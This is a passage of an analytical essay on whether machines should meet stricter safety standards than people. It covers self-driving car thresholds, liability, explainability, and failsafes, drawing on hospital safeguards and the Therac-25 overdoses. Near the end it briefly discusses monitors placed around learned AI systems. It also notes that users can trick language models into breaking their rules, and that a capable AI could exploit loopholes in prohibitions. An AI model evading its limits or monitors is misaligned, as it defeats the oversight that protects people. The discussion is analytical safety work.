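Other findings better support the charge of bias. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although the total chance of a bad outcome was nearly twice as high. Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm caused by something meant to protect us. A car sold on its safety record could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

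### Objections and replies

Average crash rates include drunk and exhausted drivers, so "safer than average" can be a low threshold. Suppose drunk and exhausted drivers do a tenth of all driving and cause 550 deaths per 10 billion miles they drive, while everyone else causes 50. The average rate is then 100. A self-driving car with a rate of 90 is 10% safer than average, but 80% more dangerous than a sober, rested driver.

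| Who switches to the car | Deaths per 10 billion miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | – |
| Everybody | 90 | −10% |
| Only sober, rested drivers | 136 | +36% |
| Only drunk or exhausted drivers | 54 | −46% |

People who care only about results can accept this objection, because they already compare the machine with whoever would otherwise drive. But the objection does count against using RAND's 10% policy as a general rule. RAND's model has no separate input for which drivers switch, although a user could approximate the effect by changing how safe the remaining human drivers are. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the cars could start with people who admit to being below-average drivers, since these drivers demand less of the technology and may have more to gain.

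A fatal crash could turn the public against self-driving cars and delay them for years. Kalra acknowledged this, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a period that included widely reported deaths. Liu and colleagues warn that a permissive policy could backfire for this reason, but they also recognise that requiring the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers could keep them from gaining the experience they need to become that safe.

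Supporters of equal results can include a backlash in the calculation. In the invented country above, suppose a notorious crash after two years leads to a ban for the remaining 18. The cars would then save only 1,000 lives. If waiting carries no such risk and test fleets need 15 years, allowing the cars now is still expected to save more lives unless the chance of a ban is above about 56%. If test fleets need only 10 years, waiting is better if that chance is above about 10%.

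Airbags stayed in use even though they harmed people early on, and manufacturers changed the designs to reduce the danger. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by 2009 but saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Airbags are an imperfect precedent for automated driving because they leave a person in control of the car.

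**Unproven benefits.** *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) objects that the safety benefits of self-driving cars were still speculative, and that fewer deaths overall could come with more deaths among cyclists. It calculates that a self-driving car would need to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. RAND's researchers conceded that there was no accepted way to establish how safe a car was before it was widely used. An equal threshold therefore doesn't help a regulator who cannot yet tell whether a machine meets it.

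Human-driven cars are also getting safer. According to Scanlon and colleagues, US road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, or about 2% a year. At that pace, a self-driving car 10% safer than today's average driver would lose its advantage in about five years if it never improved.

RAND's model lets the user assume that human-driven cars become safer over time. Some of the improvement would also benefit self-driving cars, since seat belts and airbags protect passengers whoever is driving. But automatic braking can make a human driver safer without replacing them, just as software can help a doctor read a scan. If only results matter, regulators should compare a machine working alone with a person who has that kind of help.

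## The case for asking more of machines

New self-driving cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and this can make the driving software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. In it, automated cars kill 10% fewer people than ordinary ones, but the braking accounts for the whole improvement, and the same cars would be even safer with a human driver. They call this a risk subsidy. They also cite an estimate that early buyers of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

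People who judge only by results can solve that problem with a fairer baseline. But Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that even a machine that beats a fair baseline may not be acceptable. They would require a machine to meet several conditions, and "no worse than a human driver" is one of them.

### New victims in a lower total

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every American car drives itself and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that had just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would be outraged, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

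He is probably right about the public, but that doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road. The example also combines several objections, because the victims are new, they are children, and the cars broke the law. 10,000 identical crashes also suggest a single defect, which anyone who cares about results would want engineers to fix.

In another of his examples, which isolates the problem better, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrians face three times today's risk. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean about 22,600, compared with about 40,000 road deaths of all kinds today. Total deaths would fall by about 44%, but people who cannot afford a robotaxi would be in more danger than before and get none of the benefit.

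One reply is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so nearly everyone gains from the lower total. That doesn't help people who are always in the group that loses. Suppose a program reduces the number of cancers a screening service misses from 100 to 70, but increases the number missed in women with dense breast tissue from 20 to 30. A woman who knows she has dense tissue would be better off with the old service. The clinic could keep doctors reading her scans and use the program for everyone else, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars to walk past.

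Real cases are harder to interpret. In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 robotaxi incidents were around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if they drove equally well everywhere.

A 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before. This is a stricter outcome threshold, because a machine would have to meet a limit for each group as well as one for the total. The case for it is strongest when the group put at higher risk cannot opt out and does not share in the gain.

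### Ten times safer and never worse

Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* (2026) proposes a rule to address a similar concern. The organisation's founders had loved ones who died or were seriously injured in road crashes. Under its "Gain & Guard Rule", an automated vehicle would have to pass two tests before full commercial use. First, its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must each be no more than a tenth of the rate for human drivers, averaged across its approved operating conditions and weighted by how much it drives in each. Second, none of those rates may be higher than the human rate in any single approved condition.

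In this invented example, a company's cars pass the first test for injury crashes and fail the second:

| Approved condition | Miles driven | Injury crashes expected with human drivers | Injury crashes with automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 50 million | 50 | 3 |
| City streets, except on rainy nights | 48 million | 144 | 8 |
| City streets on rainy nights | 2 million | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 100 million | 200 | 20 |

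The company's self-driving cars have a tenth as many injury crashes as human drivers overall, but 50% more on rainy nights. To meet the rule, the company would have to improve the cars or take them off city streets on rainy nights, which account for only 2% of their miles.

Someone who cares only about results should want the same thing. If people drive better than the machine on rainy nights, they should drive then. The Guard test is therefore closer to the results view than it seems. It also gives pedestrians limited protection, because a car could endanger them more than human drivers do in every condition and still pass by saving enough passengers. The framework partly addresses this by also requiring the car to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

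The Guard test is also hard to apply, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a newsletter review by an adviser on the framework who supports the rule. The narrower the operating condition, the more the result depends on luck. In the table, cars exactly as safe as people on rainy nights would still have about a 15% chance of nine or more crashes. Deaths are far too rare to compare over 2 million miles. The result also depends on how regulators divide the conditions. If they treated all city driving as one condition, the cars would pass easily, with 17 crashes against 150.

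Changing Lanes proposes a shared list of operating conditions, with a minimum amount of driving in each before regulators draw conclusions. It also proposes judging safety in each condition by more common events, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations.

The Gain test is the larger demand. In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, argues that human driving is the wrong benchmark because it causes the deaths that the technology should eliminate. He points out that commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile than driving, and wants the tenfold requirement to rise eventually to a hundredfold.

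Conner makes a good case for aiming high, but that is different from keeping a machine that is already safer than people out of wide use until it meets the higher standard. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on certain roads. A system five times as safe would cause 20, and one ten times as safe would cause 10. Each year spent waiting for the better system would mean 80 more deaths than using the first one, and the better system would then prevent 10 more deaths a year than the first. Waiting a year would save lives overall only if it brought the better system forward by more than eight years.

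The framework reduces this drawback by letting less safe systems operate in supervised pilots, for example once they are twice or four times as safe as human drivers. Regulators would decide when a company could move through the five stages from simulation to full commercial use. The stages require companies to provide more evidence of safety, while the tenfold requirement reduces the amount of harm allowed.

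Changing Lanes argues that the tenfold requirement is reasonable because Waymo already meets it. Waymo reports a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which would make its cars about 17 times as safe as human drivers on that measure. But it reports only 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or about 5.6 times as safe, so it would fail a tenfold requirement that applied to all injury crashes.

### Who answers for a death

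A driver who kills someone by running a red light may go to prison, pay damages or lose their licence, and a negligent doctor can be struck off. Koopman and Widen point out that 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light and causes a crash. They think the law should judge a computer driver the same way and hold its manufacturer responsible when it drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, even if it has halved road deaths.

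Treating AI and people equally is difficult because some penalties have no equivalent for a machine. Nobody can imprison software, and hundreds of engineers may have contributed to a fatal decision without any of them being clearly at fault. A company can pay damages and fines, and regulators can make it recall its product. Losing permission to operate is the closest equivalent to a professional losing their licence, and it can stop a whole fleet. Cruise had to suspend its operations after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

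Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators criticised both her inattention and serious deficiencies in Uber's safety culture. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charges, while the driver accepted a plea deal and received supervised probation. Koopman and Widen describe such a person as a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for someone who absorbs the blame for a technical system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

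Product liability can address the worry that nobody will be held responsible when a machine causes harm. A manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't need to show that an engineer was at fault. A large company may also be better able to pay than the average driver. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that product liability should govern harm caused by automated driving systems.

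Koopman and Widen would keep that option but add ordinary negligence claims. Proving a defect in complex software can be slow and expensive, while proving that a car ran a red light is often easy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 instead treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

Families for Safe Streets would pay victims automatically, up to a fixed amount, from a fund the whole industry pays into. The companies would settle afterwards who owed what. Changing Lanes supports compensation without proof of fault but objects that a shared fund could make the safest companies pay for the crashes of the most dangerous. It prefers the airline system, in which each carrier is liable for its own accidents and must insure against them.

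Compensation may not be enough to prevent harm. Suppose a flaw kills two people a year, the company pays $5 million for each death, and a repair costs $100 million. Over five years, the company would pay $50 million in compensation, so if it considered only money, it would leave the flaw in place. A driver who knowingly took similar risks could go to prison or die in a crash. Regulators can force a repair by ordering a recall, but in the United States they usually do so only after a pattern of complaints or injuries.

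A company can also avoid blame for crashes even if its cars are unsafe. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unpredictably that they are rear-ended twice as often as cars driven by people. The other driver may be legally at fault every time, but more people still get hurt. Koopman and Widen therefore want a machine to have a lower crash rate than human drivers, both overall and for the crashes it causes.

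Accountability is a reason to settle who pays for harm before a machine goes into service. It also gives regulators some reason to demand more evidence in advance, because penalties may deter a company less than prison and personal danger deter a driver. It does not justify a lower limit on the rate of harm, since a victim needs someone to answer for the harm however rare it is.

### The dispute over explanation

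Patients can ask a doctor why she thinks a shadow on a scan is cancer. A machine-learning system may give only a score, and its makers may not be able to say how the system produced it. Many people therefore want AI to provide an explanation before it makes important decisions.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people apply a double standard, expecting too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how much they can get from humans. Young (2022) describes research by psychologists who reached a similar view, that people mistakenly believe they understand how others make decisions. A doctor may sincerely explain her judgment with a reason that had little to do with it.

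In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London made the related argument that in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. On his view, a patient should prefer an opaque program that misses 13 cancers to a transparent one that misses 20.

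Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, splits Zerilli and colleagues' argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Even if the first is true, the second doesn't obviously follow, because two decision-makers can be equally hard to understand while one makes mistakes that are much less familiar.

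Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

One good reason to ask more of machines is that they can make mistakes people don't. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system that might not recognise a road worker in a yellow jacket as a person, because its training data included too few people in yellow clothes. A driving examiner doesn't need to test a learner for that mistake. Engineers who understood what the system relied on might find the flaw before it hurt anyone, whereas a good average score could hide it.

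Software can be easier to investigate than a person. Engineers can run the same scan through a program a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a doctor would remember the scan and might get tired. Such tests can show which details affect the program's answer, even if nobody can explain its inner workings.

Opacity is therefore a reason to require more evidence that a system is safe, particularly when it will face situations that its tests did not cover. But it doesn't justify requiring a lower error rate, because an opaque system harms no more people than a transparent one with the same well-established error rate in the same conditions. A patient who wants to challenge a decision may still need an explanation, but that is a question of fairness more than safety.

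### One approval, millions of decisions

Wrongly approving a self-driving system can lead to far more deaths than wrongly licensing one person, because the same software can run in a million cars. Koopman and Widen put the US road death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Suppose an examiner passes someone who is ten times as dangerous as the average driver and who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years. The expected result is about 0.08 additional deaths over the whole 50 years. If a regulator approves equally dangerous software for a million cars that each drive 13,000 miles a year, the expected result is about 1,600 additional deaths a year.

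Scale also increases the consequences of rejecting a good system. If the software were twice as safe as the average driver, keeping it off a million cars would lead to about 88 more deaths a year. Scale therefore makes a correct decision more valuable, which justifies spending more on evidence, but it isn't a reason for regulators to be more reluctant to approve machines.

Testing a machine also takes less effort for each decision it later makes. The 30,000-case trial in the earlier example would take most of a doctor's career. For a program that goes on to treat 3 million patients, the same trial is equivalent to 1% of its cases. Some of that advantage disappears if the maker keeps changing the program, because results from one version may not apply to the next.

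Driving examiners pass some bad drivers and fail some good ones, and these mistakes partly cancel out. Millions of drivers are also unlikely to share the same unknown fault, whereas cars with the same software can. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once. However, one update can also correct a fault in every car.

Koopman also uses scale to argue for a stricter threshold. He imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old with a licence. Each car would meet the standard society applies to young drivers, but the roads could be much more dangerous than they are today. Young drivers are now a small share of traffic, most of them improve, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A system that replaces most drivers should therefore have to be safer than the worst drivers who can get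 a licence. The results view already requires this, because it compares the machine with the people it would replace.

Cheap robotaxis could also increase the amount of driving. If they caused 10% fewer deaths per mile but people travelled 15% further, total deaths would rise by 3.5%. Koopman would therefore measure deaths per head of population as well as per mile, and count it against robotaxis if they drew passengers away from safer public transport. Robotaxis would need a lower death rate per mile to meet this standard, though the extra journeys would benefit the people who made them.

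### Decisions that no safety record can justify

Some people object to machines making life-and-death decisions, no matter how rarely the machines make mistakes. In Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), a co-author of a book on driverless cars compares road testing with a drug trial. He says a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway.

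The comparison with drug trials partly supports the other side. Researchers expect some patients in a cancer trial to die, and they compare death rates with and without the drug. They may stop a trial early because the drug is harmful, or because it works so well that withholding it would be wrong. But pedestrians near a self-driving test car usually haven't agreed to take part, as patients in a trial have. That is a reason to demand good evidence before testing on public roads, but it doesn't show that every error rate would be too high.

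A deeper objection concerns human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons that machines should not have power over human life and death because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, a machine cannot understand what it is taking away, so letting it select a person to die treats that person as an object.

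The German ethics commission applied a related idea to cars. According to Koopman and Widen, it rejected calculations that offset one person's life against another's in an unavoidable crash, though it left some room for reducing the number of innocent people hurt. Koopman and Widen suggest that when a crash looks likely, designers should let a car try to avoid it or make it less severe, but not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. Under this rule, a car could not swerve into a pedestrian to save several passengers from hitting a tree.

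German law restricts people in a similar way, so the ban on trading lives is not a special standard for machines. In 2006, the country's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because killing the innocent passengers would violate their dignity.

The best reply to Heyns's broader objection is to consider what the person at risk would want. Suppose a patient needs an operation that kills 2% of patients when a surgeon performs it and 1% when a machine does. If she understands both figures and chooses the machine, refusing her in the name of dignity would double her risk of death for a principle she doesn't share. Many heart patients already make a similar choice when they accept an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous rhythm and gives a shock without anyone's approval, and few people would say this insults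 their dignity.

That reply works for machines that try to save the person in their care. It is weaker when software decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. The patient who is denied the bed may never have agreed to let a machine decide, and may want to put their case to someone who can understand what is at stake. A lower error rate would not resolve that objection, so the objection supports reserving such choices for people rather than setting a stricter safety standard for machines.

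## The case that failsafes are harder to build for people

A hospital can tolerate a fairly error-prone worker, human or machine, if something reliably stops the errors before they hurt anyone. One argument for giving dangerous work to machines is that such failsafes are much easier to build for machines than for people. It has four steps:

1. Anyone or anything that does dangerous work for long enough will make mistakes.
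2. The number of people harmed therefore depends on how many mistakes get past the failsafes, as well as on how many mistakes there are.
3. Engineers can duplicate a machine, test it until it breaks, fit limits it cannot exceed, record what it does and repair every copy. Nobody can copy a surgeon, and surgeons get tired, hide illnesses, forget their training and very occasionally mean to do harm.
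4. A machine can therefore end up safer than a person even if it makes more mistakes, so it should do the work wherever good failsafes for it exist.

Suppose a machine makes 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 cases and a doctor makes five. If an automatic cut-off stops 95% of the machine's errors and a colleague catches half of the doctor's, the machine harms one patient in 2,000 and the doctor harms one in 400. The machine is safer as long as its cut-off stops more than 75% of its errors.

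The conclusion depends on those percentages, and real ones are hard to find. Hospitals are the best place to look, because researchers there have measured how well several safeguards against human error work.

### Property by property

| Property | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Engineers can install identical spares, though these share any design fault | A colleague can check the work or take over, but needs training and a salary |
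| Testing | Engineers can overload a specimen until it breaks | Examiners can use tests and simulators, within ethical limits |
| Hard limits | A fuse, valve or line of code can block an action | Rules and training only make an action less likely |
| Records | Designers can log every input and action | Investigators rely on notes and memory |
| Correction | One repair can go to every copy | Each person has to learn the lesson |
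| Fatigue | None, though parts wear out | Performance falls with long hours and lost sleep |
| Hidden illness | Self-tests reveal many faults, but not all | People may conceal symptoms to keep their jobs |
| Forgetting | Software stays the same until someone changes it | Rarely used skills can fade within months |
| Intent to harm | Conventional machines have no motives, but an attacker could alter many at once | A few people intend harm |
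| Unforeseen events | The response depends on a design or training that may not fit | People may notice that something is wrong and stop |

Engineers can test machines in ways that nobody can test people. In 1995, Boeing engineers bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the highest load expected in service. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, explains that engineers take many measurements during such tests to check their predictions of the device's behaviour, which they base on the properties of its parts. A mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had considered. No comparable model predicts how a surgeon will perform, and it would be unethical to test her until she collapsed.

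Fatigue makes people perform much worse. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies in which doctors in training scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on a range of tests after less than 30 hours awake. If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor would drop to about the 7th percentile of rested colleagues. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a review that found that, across many kinds of work, the risk of an accident is twice as high after about 12 hours as after eight.

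Deliberate harm is rare but very hard to guard against. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered about 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, according to a public inquiry. A second doctor had to countersign the paperwork before a cremation, but these doctors largely relied on Shipman's own account of the death.

### Surgical checklists

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams using it stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. At each pause they confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients treated before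 the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after, and found that the death rate had almost halved.

Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist. Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly how often they used one, which let researchers study the effect across the whole province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations before and after 101 hospitals introduced checklists.

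| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in the WHO study | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| The four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| 101 in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The two studies disagree less about deaths than they seem to. The fall in deaths at the four richer hospitals was small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but they rule out a halving of those odds, and complications there hardly changed.

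One possible explanation is that staff did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such reports, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. They also suggest that teams in the WHO study may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in an experiment.

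According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, replied that the study may have included too few operations, many of them too simple, and that three months may have been too soon to judge. Urbach and colleagues reject the claim that there were too few operations, and they found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients either.

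Another explanation is that the checklist helps most in hospitals that often miss a basic step, such as giving antibiotics, and less in hospitals that already do these steps reliably. At one hospital in the WHO study, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

Both studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so something else could have affected the results. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) later reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can therefore work, but a government cannot get the same result just by requiring it. Even in the WHO study, only 57% of patients received all six basic safety steps that researchers tracked once hospitals had introduced the checklist, up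 from 34% before.

### Limits on doctors' hours

Capping shift length is the most direct safeguard against tired doctors. From 2011 to 2017, first-year doctors in American hospitals could work no more than 16 hours at a stretch. Two large trials tested what happened when training programmes could ignore that limit.

The FIRST trial, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017), randomly assigned 118 surgical programmes to the standard duty-hour rules or more flexible ones. Death or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones.

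The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules, and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to call the flexible rules acceptable if they could rule out a difference of more than one percentage point. They narrowly ruled it out, but the result is still consistent with as many as nine additional deaths per 1,000 patients, so it is weak evidence that long shifts are safe.

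The 16-hour limit may also have done little to reduce fatigue. Penn Medicine, whose researchers helped run iCOMPARE, reports that first-year doctors slept about seven hours a day and that those on longer shifts slept no less.

A third trial, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), compared two schedules in children's intensive care, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of 16 hours or less. Surprisingly, doctors on the shorter shifts made 53% more serious errors. But they also looked after more patients each, and *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations on intensive care staffing, points out that the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that.

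An earlier trial at a single hospital, run by some of the same researchers, kept the number of patients per doctor constant. In that trial, eliminating 24-hour shifts reduced errors by 36%, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*. Shorter shifts can therefore make patients safer, but they may overload doctors if a hospital doesn't hire enough of them to cover the lost hours.

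### Double checks and bar codes

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Ideally, each nurse works out the dose without knowing the other's answer. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses checked independently for only 36, or 1%. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurse giving the drug shared information that could influence the other.

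Westbrook and colleagues found no clear link between compulsory double-checking and fewer errors. But only 36 of the checks were independent, so the study is weak evidence of how well a proper check would work and better evidence of how rarely busy staff carry one out. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

In a bar-code system, a computer does part of the checking. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns of any mismatch with the doctor's order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, watched nurses give about 14,000 doses at a large American hospital, in units with and without the system. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors with 11.5% of doses without bar codes and 6.8% with them. Errors that could have injured a patient fell from 3.1% to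 1.6%. Errors in copying out prescriptions, which had affected 6.1% of orders, disappeared because nobody had to copy them by hand.

These results support the claim that machine failsafes work better than human ones, though Poon and colleagues did not assign units at random. But the bar codes caught human errors, so engineers can build failsafes for people too, and some are simpler than bar codes. Anaesthetic machines have a different pattern of pins for each gas, so a nitrous oxide cylinder won't fit the oxygen socket, even if the anaesthetist is tired. This weakens the last step of the argument, because a hospital may be able to keep the nurse and add the machine as a safeguard.

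People can also defeat a machine failsafe. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) describes 15 kinds of shortcut found in American hospitals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on trolleys or door frames to scan them without going to the bed. They often had a practical reason, such as a damaged wristband or a scanner with a flat battery.

### How Therac-25 lost its interlocks

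The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the target into place. If the machine fired at X-ray strength without the target in place, the full beam hit the patient.

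An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks to prevent this. These were circuits and mechanical devices, independent of the software, that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from its older machines.

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the machine was not set up to deliver it. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not properly explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient should have received a radiation dose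 of 180 rads but may have received more than 16,500.

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault. Students at the University of Chicago triggered it while learning to use the machine, but the only result was blown fuses, because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks as a failsafe. The fault reached patients only on the Therac-25, which didn't have them.

AECL's safety analysis had left out software faults, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more patients then received overdoses. In the last case, a software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check on the turntable's position. AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the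 beam independently of the software.

The accidents support the claim that machines can have excellent failsafes, but a buyer cannot assume that a particular machine has them. A manufacturer may remove an interlock to save money or because it trusts its software too much. Being able to repair every copy of a machine helps only if the manufacturer accepts that there is a fault.

### Failures that nobody specified

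A hard limit covers only the failures that someone foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience of assessing critical software, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check the software properly against its safety requirements. Engineers have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal adequately with the failure of a single sensor.

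Learned systems make this problem worse. A simple device can enforce a dose limit on a radiotherapy machine because an engineer can specify the limit in advance. Engineers cannot build a similarly simple device to detect when software has missed a tumour on a mammogram, because they cannot list every way that a tumour might look.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting the learned part of a system as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that monitor it. If those monitors are reliable enough, the whole system can be safe even when the AI is not. They admit this is difficult for a self-driving car. A monitor that stops the car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, which usually requires another learned system. Engineers can reduce the risk by using different sensor types or restricting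 the car to simpler conditions, but part of the failsafe will still depend on training data.

General-purpose models have even less of a specification. The essay on high-reliability engineering uses the example of a hypothetical AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI that invents new businesses would be valuable because it would do work that nobody could specify in advance.

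The essay argues that it isn't enough to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to verify that it will respect their spirit. One commenter answers that engineers could still make a model extremely reliable at narrow tasks, even if they can't solve the larger problem. That would be useful, but the essay's author compares it to testing a car on a dry indoor track, which doesn't show how the car will handle cold rain at high speed.

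General-purpose models do not always stay within the limits their makers set. The essay's author points out that, despite years of work, nobody has yet made a large language model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules. A limit learned in training differs from an interlock because the same system that might misbehave also has to apply the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on such limits to "the fox guarding the henhouse". A separate system that blocks access to a drug cabinet or a bank account is closer to a real failsafe, although its designers still have to anticipate what it should block.

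People sometimes notice dangers that nobody specified. After a second Therac-25 overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could make the error message "Malfunction 54" appear at will. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce it after the earlier accident. But the same operator had pressed the key to continue when the message appeared in March, so human vigilance doesn't guarantee safety. People who supervise machines have particular trouble staying alert.

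### Which machines have the advantage

The argument works best for conventional machines whose dangers depend on a few measurable quantities, such as dose, pressure or speed, and which can stop safely. Independent interlocks on a radiotherapy machine protect against a massive overdose better than any rule or second person could.

A failsafe can partly protect against a learned system's errors if a simpler device can check the system's output. Suppose software sets insulin doses and a separate pump blocks any dose above 10 units. The pump will stop a dose of 100 units, whatever led the software to set it. But if a patient needs two units and the software sets eight, the pump will deliver a dangerous dose.

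The advantage is much smaller for software that reads scans or drives in traffic, because the most serious error is often a failure to recognise something, and the failsafe has to recognise it too. It is smallest for general-purpose models with wide access to other systems. Such machines can still be safer than people if they make few enough errors, but someone has to show this by measuring the errors, because failsafes can't be relied on to catch them.

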